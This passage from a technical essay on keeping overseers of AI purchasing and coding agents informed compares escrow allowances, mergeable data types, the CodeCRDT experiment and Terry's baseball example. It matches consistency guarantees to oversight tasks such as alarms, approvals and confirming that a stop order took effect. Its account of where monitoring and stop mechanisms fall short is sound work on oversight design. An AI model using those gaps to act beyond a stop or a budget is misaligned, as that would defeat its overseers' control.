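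Small changes to a rule can make coordination unnecessary. Two copies must coordinate to hand out order numbers from a single sequence, but if each has its own range, they can create unique numbers without coordinating. Some monitors require agents to number their own events so that missing ones can be noticed. This needs no coordination either, because only one agent adds to each sequence.

Bailis and colleagues applied the test to TPC-C, a standard database benchmark modelled on a wholesale supplier. Ten of its twelve rules passed. The other two require consecutive order numbers, so their prototype coordinated only to assign the number, which it did at the last moment on a single server. On eight servers it handled 640,000 orders a second, compared with 40,000 for the same system with locks. Purchasing agents order far too slowly to need that speed, and would benefit more from being able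 to keep working during a network failure.

The test covers only the rules that someone has written down. If the company forgets to state that it never orders from two rival suppliers at once, the copies can merge into a state in which it has. Bailis and colleagues recommend serializable transactions for anyone who can't list the rules completely. Guaranteeing that reads are up to date always requires coordination, so no choice of rules will give the overseer a current balance without it.

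### Escrow

A spending limit fails the test if every agent draws on the whole budget. With escrow, the company divides the budget in advance and each agent spends only its own part. Suppose there are 100 credits, and A, B, C and D each get an allowance of 25. If $s_i$ is what agent $i$ has spent, then

$$s_i \le 25 \text{ for each agent} \;\Rightarrow\; s_A + s_B + s_C + s_D \le 100 .$$

This holds no matter how out of date each agent's view of the others is, and even if the agents can't communicate. In Hellerstein's terms, each decision to spend has a single owner, who can make it without asking anyone.

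Escrow also gives the overseer a final all-clear. Hellerstein describes a counter that stops at 9 and a test of whether it has reached 10. "No" would normally be provisional, but this counter can't go past 9, so "no" is final. Similarly, the overseer can be sure, without reading any agent's records, that the team hasn't spent more than 100 credits, provided the software that carries out the tool calls enforces the allowances.

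The drawback is unnecessary refusals. If A has spent 20 credits and tries to spend another 10, its software refuses, even if the other three have spent nothing and the team has 80 credits left. In the laptop example, dividing the $4,000 equally would give A $1,000, too little for a $3,000 order.

Agents can transfer allowance to each other. To give A 5 credits, B first lowers its allowance by 5 and then sends A a message. A raises its allowance by 5 when the message arrives. The total never exceeds 100, because no agent can spend the 5 credits while they are in transit. If the message is lost, the credits stay unusable until someone notices. A transfer is a form of coordination, but it involves only two agents and happens only when one of them runs short.

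Cutting the budget is slower. An overseer lowering the total from 100 to 60 can't be sure the new limit holds until every agent has confirmed its smaller allowance, because an agent that has lost contact can still spend its full 25. An allowance also sets money aside before anybody knows what it is for, whereas a reservation for a pending approval ties up money for one purchase. Allowances therefore work best when the agents' needs are predictable and each purchase is small compared with the allowance.

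### Data that merges automatically

A conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT, is a data structure whose copies can accept changes separately and then merge without anyone resolving conflicts. Copies that have received the same changes end up identical, even if the changes arrived in different orders or some arrived twice.

A spending counter shows how this works. Each copy stores a running total of each agent's spending instead of a single balance, and only the agent itself can raise its total. When two copies merge, the software keeps the higher total for each agent. In the earlier lost update, where C spent $500 and D spent $700 from a balance of $4,000, the merged copy would show $500 for C and $700 for D, which gives the correct balance of $2,800. The counter prevents the lost update but not overspending, since two copies can still accept orders that together exceed the balance.

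Deletions need more care. A common method keeps one growing set of added items and another of removed items, and shows only the added items that are not in the removed set. Both sets merge without trouble, but as Hellerstein points out, a reader may see an item that someone has already removed on another copy. If the list shows which agents may make payments, an agent can still appear on it after the overseer has removed that agent.

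*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) tested this approach on coding agents that wrote in the same document at the same time. One agent wrote an outline with gaps marked as tasks, up to five others claimed the gaps and filled them in, and a final agent evaluated the result. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They built six small web applications, each 50 times in parallel and 50 times in sequence, for a total of 600 runs.

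The text merged in every run, and every copy ended up identical. The effect on speed varied.

| Application | Change in time when agents worked in parallel | Change in length of code |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | −21.1% | −11% |
| Markdown editor | −7.2% | −12% |
| Registration form | −7.1% | +10% |
| Dashboard | +29.1% | +98% |
| Pomodoro timer | +35.9% | +82% |
| Algorithm visualizer | +39.4% | +189% |

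The three slower applications also had the largest growth in code. Per character of code, parallel work was faster for every application except the Markdown editor, so Pugachev attributes most of the slowdown to the extra code rather than to coordination. But agents that can't see what the others are about to write may produce more code than the job needs, so the extra code could itself be partly a coordination problem.

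Some of the merged programs were still wrong because agents had declared the same thing twice, used incompatible types or referred to things that didn't exist. Pugachev inspected 60 runs and estimates that 5–10% had such conflicts, but the same passage gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which can't average 5–10% in any mix. The experiment therefore shows that these conflicts occur, but not how often. The compiler found fewer errors per character in the parallel versions of five applications. A language model rated the parallel code 25% higher for performance and 7.7% lower for code quality, but no human checked its ratings.

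The method of claiming tasks can also let two agents start the same task. An agent writes its name beside a task, waits 50 milliseconds, rereads the entry and starts work if its name is still there. Pugachev argues that this lets at most one agent take each task, because all copies will agree on one name. But 50 milliseconds is only the median time for an update to arrive, and 5% of updates take more than 200 milliseconds. If C and D claim a task together and C's name wins but takes 120 milliseconds to reach D, D will already have started. Pugachev doesn't report how often this happened. Because choosing one winner isn't monotonic, a fixed wait can make double claims rarer but can't rule them out, though a single program that hands out the tasks could.

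### Whether convergence is enough

In the slides for their position paper, Yang and colleagues argue that eventual consistency is not enough for teams of agents, because copies can converge on a state that breaks the application's rules. This is especially likely when an agent has spent a long time reasoning from information that has since changed. They accept that CRDTs suit independent operations, but note that agents' work often depends on rules that connect several files or records.

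In the main example, a coding agent reads a file and writes a program that calls one of the file's functions, `f_A`. Meanwhile, a second agent renames the function `func_A`. Because the two agents edited different files, the text merges without conflicts, but the program fails as soon as it runs. The broken references in Pugachev's merged programs are errors of the same kind.

The best reply is that some rules do need coordination, and invariant confluence can identify which. "Every function that a program calls must exist" has the same form as the rule about suppliers. It still holds after merging if agents only add functions, but can fail if they delete or rename them. The second agent could therefore add `func_A`, leave `f_A` working and let a later clean-up remove the old name once nothing calls it. Only the clean-up needs coordination, and it can run when nobody is waiting. Databases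 often handle deletions like this, marking an item as deleted at once and freeing the space later.

A company can also let some conflicts happen and repair them. Hellerstein and Alvaro mention online shops that sell an item without first checking that it is in stock, then apologize and send a coupon if it isn't. Code is fairly easy to repair because a compiler or a test often reveals the error before anyone uses the program. In the CAID comparison that Yang and colleagues cite, agents that worked on separate copies and checked the result when merging did better than agents in a shared workspace.

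The reply is much weaker for payments and emails, which nobody can take back. It also depends on someone having written the rules down. An agent's plan may rest on a dozen facts it read in prose, and no database can test a rule about those. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, since Yang and colleagues limit their claim to agents that share changeable state during long reasoning, and accept that agents with separate inputs run less risk.

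### Guarantees for different overseers

How much consistency a reader needs also depends on how the reader will use the answer. *Replicated Data Consistency Explained Through Baseball* (Terry, 2013) illustrates this with the score of a single game, stored as two numbers on several servers. The visitors have 2 runs and the home team has 5. If a read of each number can return any value it has held, a reader may get any of 18 scores, 10 of which never occurred. For example, the reader may see the visitors leading 1–0, although they were never ahead.

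Terry then finds the weakest guarantee that each reader can accept:

- The scorekeeper needs only read-your-writes, because nobody else changes the score.
- The umpire needs the latest score in the ninth inning, to decide whether the game is over.
- A radio reporter can give an old score, but it must be one that really occurred, and the next report must not go backward.
- A sportswriter who goes out to dinner for an hour after the game needs a score that is at most an hour old.
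- A fan who follows the season's statistics needs only eventual consistency.

The table applies the same method to overseers.

| Oversight task | Weakest guarantee that suffices | Wait for others? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later audit | All records up to a stated time, in the order in which actions took effect | Only for late records | Mostly inference |
| Trend watching | Eventual consistency, plus monotonic reads for running totals | No | Inference |
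| Alarm | Eventual consistency, if no later record can withdraw the alarm | No | Theorem and experiment |
| Approval of an irreversible act | A check of the current state in the same step as the act, or money set aside beforehand | Yes, unless the agent already has the money | Experiment |
| Confirmation that a stop is complete | Evidence from every gateway and about all work in transit | Yes, for all of them | Proof and experiment |

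Like the sportswriter, an auditor works after the period under review is over, so waiting for late records does little harm, and an hour-old copy will do for last month's orders. But reporting that nobody broke a rule requires complete records. The choice of consistency guarantee for auditors is an inference, though Khan's finding that LangGraph's transcripts can list tool calls in the wrong order supports the need for the true order.

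A manager who watches monthly spending can use slightly old data, like the fan in Terry's example, because the trend will look much the same without this morning's orders. Monotonic reads keep a running total from appearing to fall when the screen switches to a less up-to-date copy of the data. The chart should also show how old its data is. This row is based on Terry's reasoning about roles, and experiments that test it on people overseeing AI agents are hard to find.

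The alarm row follows from the CALM theorem, provided the alarm reports that something happened, not that something is missing. The monitors Nguyen and colleagues built support it in practice, though they watched ordinary programs, not AI agents. A few detections took many seconds, so an overseer who needs an alarm in time to prevent the agent's next step also needs a limit on the delay.

Before an irreversible act, the system must either check the budget in the same step as the act or have already reserved the money for the agent. Reading the latest value is enough for the umpire because nobody can change the score during a break in play, but other purchasing agents can spend the money between a separate check and the purchase. With either safeguard, the overseer's screen can be slightly out of date without causing an overspend. Peng and Wu's scripted tests support this row, since no purchase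 went through on a stale approval when their system rechecked or reserved the budget.

Confirming a stop is the most demanding task, because the overseer must establish that B can no longer act anywhere. Read-your-writes is enough to show the overseer that the ledger contains the stop order, but not that any component has acted on it. Liu, Yu and Zhang showed by proof and experiment that a receiver's acknowledgement is not enough either. Detecting a failed stop is much easier, because one new payment by B after the gateways should have begun refusing its calls proves the failure, whichever copy of the records it appears in.
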